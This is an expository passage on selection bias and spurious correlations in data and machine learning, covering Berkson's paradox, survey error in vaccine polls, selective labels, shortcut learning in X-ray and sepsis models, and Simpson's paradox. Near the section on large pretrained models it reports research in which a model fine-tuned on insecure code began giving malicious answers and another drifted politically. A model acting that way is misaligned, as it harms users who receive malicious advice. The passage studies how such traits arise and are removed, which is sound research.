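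This is Berkson's paradox, named after Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician who described it in hospital data in the 1940s. Both diseases affect admission, and looking only at cases that share an effect creates a statistical link between its causes. No single base-rate correction can remove this link, because the selection ratio differs between people with and without B. People with B are equally likely to enter the data whether or not they have A, but people without B enter only if they have A.

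Real hospitals also admit people for other reasons, which weakens the false pattern. If this hospital also admitted a fifth of people with neither disease, 36% of inpatients without B would have A, still well above the 10% of those with B.

The same mechanism can hide a real pattern. Suppose A occurs in 36% of people with B and 10% of everyone else, and the hospital again admits a fifth of people with neither disease. Then 36% of inpatients have A whether or not they have B, and the link disappears. An analyst searching the hospital's data for risk factors for A would discard B, although people with B are more than three times as likely to have A as other people.

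### What a sample can show about its own selection

Bareinboim and colleagues found that biased data alone are enough to recover P(Y | X) if and only if the outcome Y is independent of S once X is known. Otherwise, no method can recover it without further assumptions or data. To check for independence, a researcher draws a causal diagram, with arrows from each quantity to those it affects, including S, and looks for paths between Y and S that remain open once X is known. A program can check even large diagrams quickly.

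The proof describes two worlds that produce the same sample. In the first, half the cases at every X are positive, but 80% of positives enter the data and only 20% of negatives. In the second, 80% of cases at every X are positive, and selection doesn't depend on the outcome. Both samples contain 80% positives at every X. More data would make the estimate of that 80% more precise but wouldn't show whether the true rate is 50% or 80%.

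The two worlds have the same data but different diagrams, so someone who knows how the data arose has to supply the diagram. Bareinboim and colleagues concede that this is demanding, but they argue that every method for removing selection bias relies on such knowledge, stated or not. Randomised experiments don't remove the need for it. In their example of a job training study, people with higher incomes are more likely to report their earnings, and that would be true even if a lottery had decided who got the training.

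Some selection can be detected. An analyst who compares the sample with a census may find too many men, which reveals selection on sex, though a sample with the right proportion of men may still be skewed in other ways. Bareinboim and colleagues also mention rare situations in which selection can be detected from the data alone. One example is four quantities linked in a ring, where each opposite pair becomes independent once the other two are known. Barring coincidence, no causal structure produces that pattern without selection. Few datasets contain such a pattern, and finding one would not be enough to work out how to correct the probabilities.

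### When millions of answers are worth a few hundred

A large dataset may seem safer because its random errors are small. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that remains. Let G be the quantity of interest for each person, such as 1 for a Trump voter and 0 for anyone else, and let f be the fraction of the population in the data. The average in the data is the population average of S × G divided by f. Subtracting the population average of G leaves the covariance of S and G divided by f. A covariance is a correlation ρ times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of S is √(f(1 − f)), so

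$$\bar G_{\text{data}}-\bar G_{\text{population}}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma$$

where σ is the standard deviation of G. The formula is pure algebra and holds for every dataset in which the recorded answers are true. Meng calls ρ, the correlation between a person's answer and their presence in the data, the data defect correlation.

From a large survey of the 2016 American election, Meng estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Trump. That looks negligible. If 1% of a population split evenly between Trump and others responded, it would mean that 0.95% of his voters answered and 1.05% of the rest. But the error would be

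$$0.005\times\sqrt{99}\times 0.5\approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 people has a typical error of that size. One percent of eligible American voters is about 2.3 million people, so their answers would be worth about 400 random ones. An analyst who took the 2.3 million for a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.07 points. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: more data make people surer of a wrong answer.

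The size of the population matters because random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, typically within about 1/√N for a population of N people. For the roughly 140 million Americans who voted in 2016, that is less than 0.0001, and a correlation that small is unlikely when people decide for themselves whether to respond. If ρ were 0.05, even data on half the electorate, some 115 million people, would give an estimate no more accurate than one from 400 random responses.

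The formula also applies to calibration checks. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 10% risk of death for a hospital's discharged patients, but the hospital can trace only a fifth of them. Let G be the outcome minus the predicted risk. G has a standard deviation of about 0.3. If the correlation between G and being traced is 0.05, perhaps because deaths reach the hospital through official registers, the error is 0.05 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.03. The hospital will measure a death rate of 13% and conclude that the model is miscalibrated. Doubling the number of patients won't reduce the error if the hospital still traces a fifth of them in the same way.

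Meng says a dataset cannot reveal its own ρ, at least not directly, because everyone in the data has S = 1 and there is nobody to compare them with. Knowing f limits how large ρ can be, but in the election example the limit is about 0.1, which would allow an error of 50 points. He suggests learning ρ from past cases in which the truth later became known, as it does after an election, and using those values to judge how wrong the next survey might be.

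### Vaccine surveys and official counts

Covid vaccination allowed a rare test of survey accuracy, because governments counted doses while pollsters asked people whether they'd had one. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three American surveys with the official figures. A survey run through Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, and by May 2021 it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses, was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited from randomly sampled addresses, came much closer. By Meng's measure, the 250,000 Facebook responses were only as informative as fewer than ten random ones.

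The Facebook survey had weights meant to prevent this. According to *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates of COVID-19 Vaccine* (2023), Facebook showed an invitation at the top of the feed to a daily sample of its adult users, and the weights adjusted for non-response by age and gender. They did not adjust for education. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports that, after weighting, only 21% of the American respondents had less than a college education, compared with 39% of adults in general.

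Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison for India between May and September 2021, where the mismatch was worse. Even after weighting, 66% of the Facebook respondents were men and 74% had been to college, compared with 52% and 13% in the census. The survey had about 25,000 responses a week and overstated the share of people with a first dose by 37 percentage points on average. The correlation between vaccination and presence in the data was about 0.004, but the respondents were such a small part of the population that √((1 − f)/f) was 224. Since σ is between 0.4 and 0.5 for any vaccination rate from 20% to 80%, multiplying the correlation, 224 and σ gives an error of 36 to 45 points. Yang and colleagues estimated that a typical week's 25,000 responses were as informative as two random ones.

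A telephone survey of about 2,700 Indians a week was more accurate, but its average error was still 14 points. Its weights also took account of education, income, social group and rural residence, and the weighted sample closely matched the census on the characteristics that Yang and colleagues compared. Even so, the survey was only about as accurate as a random sample of nine people. The match with the census evidently didn't show that its vaccination estimates were reliable. People who answer a pollster's call may differ from their neighbours in ways that no census records. Some may also have claimed a dose they hadn't had, and weights can't correct that error.

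von Glasenapp (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, compared 50 German surveys with official counts. The median error was 9.8 points for people aged 18 to 59, whom 34 of the surveys covered, and 6.2 points for older people. Weights generally helped. In the younger group, surveys that drew random samples and combined web questionnaires with paper or telephone had a median error of only 4 points. Web surveys without random sampling varied most, and some of them were among the most accurate.

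The direction of the German errors changed during the campaign. In the younger group, seven of the eight surveys that began by June 2021 underestimated the vaccination rate, while 23 of the 26 later ones overestimated it. A correction based on the early surveys would have made most of the later estimates worse. This weakens Meng's proposal to learn ρ from earlier cases, at least when the measured quantity is changing quickly.

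A survey that gets levels badly wrong can still be useful for estimating changes or differences. If it puts the vaccination rate at 57% one week and 62% the next, while the true rate rises from 20% to 25%, both estimates are 37 points too high but the change is right. Yang and colleagues found that both Facebook surveys had larger effective sample sizes for weekly changes than for levels, and the American one also did better on the difference between women and men. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, defended the American survey on similar grounds. They argue that no single number can summarise a survey's suitability for every purpose, and that for deciding which areas need resources, its effective sample size was thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week. The defence is fair, but it works only if the bias is about the same in the weeks, groups or areas being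 compared, and nobody can check that without official counts for some of them.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if a judge releases him. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The records contain information about everyone but outcomes only for the people an earlier decision-maker accepted. The pneumonia records had the same gap, since they covered only patients doctors had admitted.

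Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have the same income and credit history. A loan officer interviews them and lends to 700, of whom 63, or 9%, default. A model trained on the bank's records will give every such applicant a 9% risk. The bank then replaces the officer with the model and lends to all 1,000. If 90 of the 300 applicants the officer would have refused also default, there are 153 defaults in total, or 15.3%. A held-out test would not have revealed this, just as it did not reveal the danger to the asthma patients.

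The problem comes from the interview, which affected the officer's decision but left no record. If the officer had used only recorded findings, this would be selection on inputs. The model would then be right about any kind of applicant who sometimes got a loan, and would have no data on kinds who never did.

Without assumptions, the bank can still calculate bounds. Between 0 and 300 of the refused applicants would have defaulted, so the overall rate lies between 6.3% and 36.3%. If the bank assumes that refused applicants are at least as risky as accepted ones, the lower bound rises to 9%. A range this wide is often useless for a decision, but it shows how much the model's precise 9% depends on an assumption.

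Differences between officers can narrow the range. Suppose the bank assigns applicants to officers at random, and a more lenient officer lends to 900 of a similar group of 1,000, with 123 defaults. Only 100 outcomes are missing, so the default rate for such applicants lies between 12.3% and 22.3%, apart from chance variation, and the model's 9% is too low.

Better records would give an actual estimate. Suppose the officer wrote a note after every interview. The notes are favourable for 600 applicants, who all got loans, and 33 of them (5.5%) defaulted. They are unfavourable for 400, of whom 100 got loans anyway and 30 (30%) defaulted. Bareinboim and colleagues give a formula that combines the default rates among borrowers with the frequency of each kind of note c among all applicants:

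$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_c P(y\mid x,c,S=1)\,P(c\mid x)=0.6\times5.5\%+0.4\times30\%=15.3\%$$

The result is correct if, among applicants with the same kind of note, the officer's decision was unrelated to their chance of default. If she gave the 100 loans to the most promising of the 400, the estimate is still too low. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) uses the term "privileged information" for extra variables like the note that let an analyst recover P(Y | X) when outcomes are missing for systematic reasons.

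The bank could also learn the missing outcomes by lending to a random 30 of the 300 refused applicants. If nine default, the estimated default rate for the refused group is 30%, give or take 16 percentage points, which puts the overall rate at 15.3%, give or take five points. A bank may consider the losses worthwhile, but few people would want a court to release defendants at random to get better data. No algorithm can determine whether the knowledge is worth the risk.

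Without notes or an experiment, an analyst can replace the missing facts with a mathematical assumption. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) applies this approach to women's employment. Wages are observed only for women who have jobs. A woman who took a job despite having little reason to work probably got an unusually good offer, so in groups where few women work, the observed wages overstate what a typical woman could earn. Heckman treats this overstatement as a variable missing from the wage equation, estimates it and adds it to the equation.

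The method has two steps. The first estimates each woman's chance of having a job from facts such as age and children, and expresses it as a point c on the normal curve, so that the area to the left of c, Φ(c), equals that chance. The second step fits the wages of working women with an extra term:

$$E[\text{wage}\mid x,\text{employed}]=\beta x+k\,\frac{\varphi(c)}{\Phi(c)}$$

Here βx is the average wage that women with findings x could earn, φ(c) is the height of the curve at c, and k measures how strongly the hidden influences on employment and wages go together. The fraction is 0.80 for women with a 50% chance of having a job and 0.20 for those with a 90% chance. If k is $2 an hour, observed wages are $1.60 too high in the first group and about $0.40 too high in the second, so a direct comparison of the two groups would be off by $1.20.

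Stata, a statistics package, carries out both steps automatically, but it can't establish that the method's assumptions are true, because the wages of women who work don't show what women who don't work would have been offered. Bareinboim and colleagues note that the method relies on linear equations and normally distributed hidden influences. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) concludes that without such assumptions about the form of the equations, nobody can correct for selection in the model of women's employment.

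### Records that let an outsider judge

An outsider can choose among these repairs only if somebody has recorded how the data were produced. If a developer discloses that half the training cases were positive, a user who knows the local base rate can correct the model's 80% to 3.9%. Without this disclosure, the user has no reason to doubt the 80%.

Several standards cover this information. In 2018, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, questionnaires in which a dataset's creators explain why and how they collected the data, whom or what the data represent, what is missing, and which uses would be unwise. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, covers where the data came from, which patients were eligible, how the researchers defined the outcome, and how they handled missing values.

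PROBAST+AI, from 2025, is for people who assess such models. They answer questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis, then judge the risk of bias. A paper could satisfy TRIPOD+AI by stating that its data came from a specialist clinic and still do badly on PROBAST+AI if its model is meant for family doctors. A language model could probably find the relevant sentences in a paper, but deciding whether the clinic's patients differ from a family doctor's in a way that matters takes medical knowledge, and sometimes data that neither the paper nor the assessor has.

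Evidence on how well researchers follow these standards is limited. In an editorial, Cabitza and colleagues write that developers of medical models seldom do proper external validation, which means testing a model on independently collected data. They say many developers use held-out cases from the same population, neglect calibration and never check the model again after deployment. They want leading journals to reject papers that lack an external test and calibration results. They argue for stricter rules but give no count of how many papers comply with the existing ones.

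Good documentation also has limits. The Facebook survey's organisers published their weighting method, so outsiders could see that it left out education and suspect that the vaccination estimates were too high. But they could not have worked out from those documents that the error was 17 points, which Bradley and colleagues needed the official count to measure.

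## Telling a real pattern from an artefact

Even full documentation of a dataset doesn't show which of its patterns a model should use. Machine-learning researchers call the unwanted ones spurious correlations. Statisticians use the term for quantities that vary together by chance or because they share a cause, although neither affects the other. By that definition, the link between moonlight and tides is spurious. The moon's position governs both, so the brightest and darkest nights of the month bring the largest tides, but changing the amount of light would not change the tides. A sailor without a tide table could still rely on the link for years to predict when the largest tides will come.

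### What researchers mean by "spurious"

The tide example comes from *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024). Bell and Wang analysed 65 papers and found that researchers tend to avoid the statistical definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, it fails on new data, a person wouldn't use it, or using it does harm.

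The same correlation can pass one of these standards and fail another. Online comments that mention gay people are abusive more often than other comments, because gay people receive a lot of abuse. The pattern is stable, so it passes the test of new data. But a filter that relies on it will also delete harmless comments by people who mention that they are gay, so the pattern is spurious by the standard of harm.

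Each standard also needs information from outside the data. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a picture of an angler holding up a fish has the label "tench", the fish's species. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the list of labels has no entry for anglers. Researchers who require a pattern to hold on new data must specify which new data, since no pattern holds under every possible change. If a system is meant to outperform doctors, it may have to use cues that doctors don't.

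The observer chooses the standard for calling a correlation spurious, and to that extent Bell and Wang are right to conclude that spuriousness depends on the observer. But once somebody has named the task and the target population, whether the correlation holds there is a question of fact.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The standards conflict most over adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. In a well-known case, a change too small for people to notice made a network label a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers assumed that such networks had fitted random noise in their training pictures.

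Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested a different explanation. They took a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, picked a new label at random for each one, and adjusted its pixels slightly until an existing network classified it under the new label. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat" but still look like a dog. A new network trained on these pictures and their new labels got about 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs right, where guessing would get 10%.

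Only the tiny adjustments connected the training pictures with their labels, so the adjustments must contain information that also holds for unaltered photographs. In a harder version, all pictures from a given class received the label of the same other class, so the visible shapes pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still got about 44% right.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature f as any number computed from a picture x, scaled to average zero. With two classes, coded y = 1 and y = −1, f is useful if it tends to have the same sign as y. It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ:

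$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y f(x)]>0 \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\big]>0$$

The invisible features are useful but not robustly useful. They hold on new photographs, yet no person would use them.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that such features could be artefacts, like the lens flare in a photograph, rather than noise or real properties of the objects. A flare predicts where the light source is, but its shape comes partly from the lens. Whether it counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. A film director may want flares for their look, whereas a viewer who takes one for a ray gun has made a mistake.

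Buckner suggests checking whether very different methods find the same feature. Agreement between similar networks is weak evidence, because they may share a defect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared label-trained networks with networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. The invisible features that had helped the label-trained networks were of little use to the others, and the paper describes these features as shortcuts tied to a way of training. This supports the view that they are artefacts, although one method may miss a real feature that another can detect.

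The same verdict may not apply to all adversarial examples. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes invisible features entangled with visible ones from invisible features that are artefacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular network's weights rather than directly using predictive features.

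### Search and leakage

Chance can also produce a false pattern, even when nothing is odd about the pictures or patients. Suppose a hospital tests 100 models, each no better than a coin toss, on the same 400 held-out patients. Chance typically moves each model's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points from 50%, and the best of the 100 will score about 56%. A single such model would score that high less than once in 100 attempts, so a report that mentions only the best model makes its score look like evidence of a real pattern.

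Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, analyses the same problem for trading rules. If K independent rules have no predictive power, the largest of their test statistics, ignoring sign, is roughly

$$\sqrt{2\ln(2K)}$$

For 100 rules, this approximation gives 3.3. The exact average is lower, about 2.75, but still above 1.96, the conventional threshold for significance. Similarity between rules reduces the effective K. If the 100 rules are ten rules in ten near-identical versions each, the effective K is 10 and the largest statistic averages about 1.9.

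Testing the winning model on data not used in the search removes this advantage. A held-out set can no longer be used this way once the developer has chosen among models with it, and often nobody has recorded how many models were tried.

Leakage means that a model's inputs contain information its user won't have when making the decision. Nikolopoulos gives examples that are easy to overlook. An analyst may scale each day's figures by an average over the whole period, which includes later days, or test a strategy only on companies that survived to the end.

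His remedy for both problems is to run the entire procedure, from raw data to final choice, on artificial prices that nobody could predict. If the procedure still finds a significant success on later, unused data, something in it is creating false patterns. A program can run this audit without anyone first naming a suspicious pattern. But the audit can't catch artefacts that exist only in the real data.

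### Why fitting favours shortcuts

In photographs, cows mostly appear against grass and camels against sand. A model that learns the backgrounds will do well on a held-out test and then label a cow on a beach as a camel. The background is a shortcut, an artefact that a model relies on because it predicts the answer in the training data. As with the asthma rule, nothing in the fitting algorithm discourages this reliance, and under common conditions the algorithm even favours some of it.

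In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study this in a setting where the label depends only on the object, but the object and background are correlated. In a simplified version, let x be 1 for a boat and −1 for a truck, and y be 1 for water and −1 for road. The background matches the object in 90% of pictures, so the correlation is α = 0.8. The model's score is a weighted sum, w<sub>x</sub>x + w<sub>y</sub>y, and its target is x.

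With unlimited data, plain fitting gives the object a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0. Real data are limited and noisy, so developers usually add a penalty, λ(w<sub>x</sub>² + w<sub>y</sub>²), that discourages large weights. The best weights then become

$$w_x=\frac{1+\lambda-\alpha^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\alpha^2} \qquad w_y=\frac{\alpha\lambda}{(1+\lambda)^2-\alpha^2}$$

With λ = 0.5, the object gets a weight of 0.53 and the background 0.25. The penalty applies to squared weights, so splitting a weight reduces it. Two weights of 0.5 incur half the penalty of a single weight of 1. A boat on water now scores 0.78 and a boat on a road only 0.29, so a little noise could make the model classify the boat on a road as a truck.

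Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest held-out error lies in a range where the model's reliance on the background is positive and increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on held-out pictures therefore gets a model that uses the water as a shortcut, because the boats in those pictures are on water too. The proof covers linear regression, and experiments with coloured digits and small photographs support the result.

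A held-out test can also fail to distinguish between models that perform differently on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image network on the same photographs and varied only the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on held-out photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated or otherwise degraded ones. The researchers found similar differences when they tested networks for diagnosing eye disease on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. If two cues predict the label equally well in training, chance may determine which one a model uses, and picking the copy with the best held-out score doesn't help.

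### Chest X-rays and a sepsis alarm

Two studies of chest X-rays made shortcuts a familiar problem in medicine. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained and tested networks on about 158,000 images from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on images from both had an AUROC of 0.93 on held-out images from those two systems and 0.82 on images from the third, in Indiana.

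The networks could identify almost perfectly which hospital an image came from. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.86. The hospital is a real predictor across the pooled data, but it is useless to a doctor at Mount Sinai because all her patients are at the same hospital.

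*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), by Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee, examines networks trained to detect Covid in X-rays. The public collections it studied took images of Covid patients from one source and of other people from another, so any feature that identified the source also identified the Covid patients. The networks' AUROC was close to 1 on held-out images from these collections but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The researchers found that the networks relied partly on text markers at the edge of the image and on the position of the patient's shoulders.

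Hospitals were already using the Epic sepsis model when outsiders tested it. The model, made by a large supplier of medical-records software, warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the systems that hospitals adopted on weak evidence, in this case the company's own internal validation. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) checked it against 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 the company had reported. At the alarm threshold the study examined, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

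A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), suggests that leakage inflated even these modest scores. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a standard test for suspected sepsis, the model did little better than chance. Much of its apparent predictive ability seems to have come from records of what the doctors already suspected.

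### Large pretrained models

Those systems learned one task from one dataset. Today's language models first learn from enormous amounts of varied text, which might make them less dependent on the quirks of any single dataset, but the evidence so far is mixed.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models of similar design, though RoBERTa had more extensive pretraining. Both then learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut in this task is to say "yes" whenever the sentences share many words. On a test designed to defeat that shortcut, where guessing gets 50%, BERT scored about 52% and RoBERTa 74%.

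Pretraining brought no such gain on toxic comments. The researchers divided the comments into 16 groups, one for toxic and one for harmless comments about each of eight identities, such as religions or sexual orientations. BERT was right 59% of the time in its worst group, and RoBERTa 56% in its worst. Pretraining on more text apparently weakened a shortcut based on word overlap but not the association between identity and abuse. Both models are tiny by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the newest models fail.

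Evidence on a larger model comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small, specialised dataset. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions about ethics or personal matters. This didn't happen when the training examples presented the same code as teaching material. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect as a shortcut, in which every example combined the task with the manner of a malicious programmer, so fine-tuning could not separate the two.

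The problem also appeared in a model with 32 billion parameters. When a model was fine-tuned on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users, its answers on unrelated political topics moved to the right. Large models can evidently learn shortcuts from narrow data even after broad training.

### What each detection method can miss

External validation revealed the problems with the X-ray networks and the sepsis model, and it can do so even when nobody suspects a particular cue. But a lower score at a new site doesn't identify the cue, since it may reflect a different mix of patients. A model that relies on a shortcut present at both sites will also pass, as the asthma rule probably would have. Ravuru and Srivastava note that comparing text datasets can reveal a false pattern only if at least one of them lacks it, which is rare when their makers followed similar labelling procedures.

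A tool with a good external score may still not be useful. Reinke and colleagues describe software that spots polyps during bowel examinations. It had improved detection in earlier tests, but in a randomised trial in ordinary practice it didn't increase detection of the growths that matter. It also produced more irrelevant findings and made the procedure longer.

Subgroup tests can find a shortcut without a second dataset. BERT classified 92.6% of all comments correctly, but only 59% of those in its worst group. Like multicalibration, these tests cover only groups that somebody has labelled.

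Saliency maps colour the parts of an input that most influenced a prediction. Zech and colleagues used them to find the metal token. A bright spot outside the body strongly suggests an artefact, but one on the lung is harder to interpret, because the network may be responding to disease or to the way a scanner renders tissue. Some maps also hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' weights with random numbers and found that several popular kinds of map changed very little.

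Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, report a wider criticism that heatmaps often help researchers form an intuition without giving them a claim they could refute. What researchers find inside the network can also be ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, all the doctors in a translation model's training data are men and all the men are doctors. A unit in the network that responds to doctors could equally be responding to men, and researchers can only tell which by testing the model on sentences outside that data.

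Altering the suspected cue gives more direct evidence. DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays, and the predictions changed. But the tester must already have a cue in mind, and an edit may change more than intended. For example, removing "never" from a sentence can alter its meaning as well as its wording.

### Automated discovery

People have usually found shortcuts by chance or intuition, as Lee and colleagues observe. UNMASK, the program that Ravuru and Srivastava built, automates the search for text classifiers. It works in four steps:

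1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false.
2. The program runs the code on 5,000 examples and keeps patterns that are clearly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. This guards against the false discoveries that a large search produces.
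3. A language model edits examples to remove a pattern while preserving the correct answer, and a second language model checks the edits. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern.
4. The program uses the confirmed patterns to divide the training data into balanced groups, on which it retrains part or all of the classifier.

In the sentence task, the program selected ten patterns, including the known ones about word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One combination of words multiplied the odds of a label by ten in the data, but neither model relied on it. Inspecting the data alone would have wrongly suggested that they did, so a strong correlation in a dataset does not prove that a model uses it.

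For toxic comments, six of the ten patterns the program found contained words for identities, although it had no identity labels. These six patterns covered all but two of the eight identities, "male" and "female". Retraining raised BERT's accuracy in its worst group from 59.0% to 71.8% but lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used group labels assigned by people had reached 70.1% in the worst group.

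The program can only find patterns that fit into a line of code, which excludes most matters of topic and style. Its edits often remove several patterns at once, so the measured effect may exaggerate the importance of each. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the correct answer.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for shortcuts in a model's weights. They fine-tune the model once, find the strongest single direction in which its weights moved, and discard the result. Then they fine-tune the original model again while blocking movement in that direction. When the model was fine-tuned on insecure code, this removed the malicious answers and kept 98% of the performance on the task. When it was fine-tuned on financial advice, this more than halved the political drift.

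The method doesn't need a description of the shortcut, but it assumes that the unwanted trait is much harder for the pretrained model to predict than the task is, and so produces larger changes in the weights. A stereotype that the model learned in pretraining would be easy to predict, so the method could overlook it.

### Deciding which cue is illegitimate

Ravuru and Srivastava call their program fully automated, and it does run without further human labelling, but its instructions contain the judgement about which patterns are legitimate. The language model is told to propose patterns that are "not logically necessary for the classification task", which assumes an account of what the task requires. For the sentence task, most of that account comes from logic. Whether one sentence follows from another doesn't depend on how many words they share.

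The result for film reviews is less clear-cut. The program found words that strongly predicted whether a review was favourable, tested 13 of them, and reported that BERT didn't exploit any. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the right answer, because words of praise are what the task is about. But the edits had to keep each review's sentiment, so "wonderful" might become "superb", and a classifier that relies on words of praise in general would still give the same answer. The result shows that BERT didn't depend on those particular words, but the researchers, not the program, decided that relying on praise is legitimate.

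Gilligan-Lee and colleagues advise inspecting the direction that their method finds and making a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove it. A trait that is an artefact in one application, such as a cautious tone, may be wanted in another, such as a model that gives medical advice.

Automation thus saves people from inspecting cues one by one, and a language model can apply a stated standard to thousands of them. Someone still has to set that standard by specifying the task, where the model will be used and which errors matter most. In toxic comment detection, for example, one of the retraining methods produced a classifier from UNMASK's groups that was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities, but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight, than one based on a simple list of predictive words. It would therefore silence fewer innocent people but let through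 more abuse. A program can measure both error rates, but nobody can tell from the comments which error the forum's users would prefer.

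## Causation: what the data cannot settle

Suppose a hospital finds that patients who took a certain drug survived more often than patients who didn't, at every site and in every year, and it has ruled out every artefact it can think of. The hospital still doesn't know whether giving the drug to more patients would save any of them.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts such questions into three layers, which *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines exactly. An association describes how quantities vary together when nobody interferes. For example, P(y | x) is the share of survivors among patients who took a drug. An intervention sets a quantity from outside, regardless of the value it would otherwise have had. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the share who would survive if everyone had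 to take the drug. A counterfactual concerns how a case that has already turned out one way would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a patient who went without the drug and died would have lived if she had taken it.

An association can differ greatly from the effect of an intervention. Suppose someone rolls two dice and reports their sum as 2. If she is reporting truthfully, both dice show 1, so the difference between them is certainly 0. If she had decided to report 2 whatever she rolled, the difference is 0 with its usual probability of 1/6.

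In a medical example from the same paper, 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. Yet if everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody could. The drug helps patients with a natural resistance to the disease and kills the rest. Doctors mostly prescribed it for high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients have, so most of the people who took it were resistant. The counterfactual probability that an untreated survivor would have survived with the drug is only about 11%.

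Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate all these figures because they wrote down the mechanism themselves. A hospital has only its records, from which it can calculate the 74% and the 32%.

### One table, two answers

Take 1,000 patients, half of whom received a treatment.

| Group | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
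| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

Treated patients died more often overall but less often within each group. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. If "severe" describes the patients' condition on arrival, the reversal occurred because doctors gave the treatment mostly to severe cases, who were more likely to die anyway. Severity is then a confounder, a common cause of treatment and death.

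The remedy is to compare like with like and then average over the whole population. Writing z for severity, and assuming it is the only confounder, the death rate under an intervention is

$$P(\text{death}\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(\text{death}\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

Half of all patients have severe cases, so the death rate would be 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5% if everyone were treated and 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30% if nobody were. Treating everyone therefore saves 12.5 lives per 100 patients.

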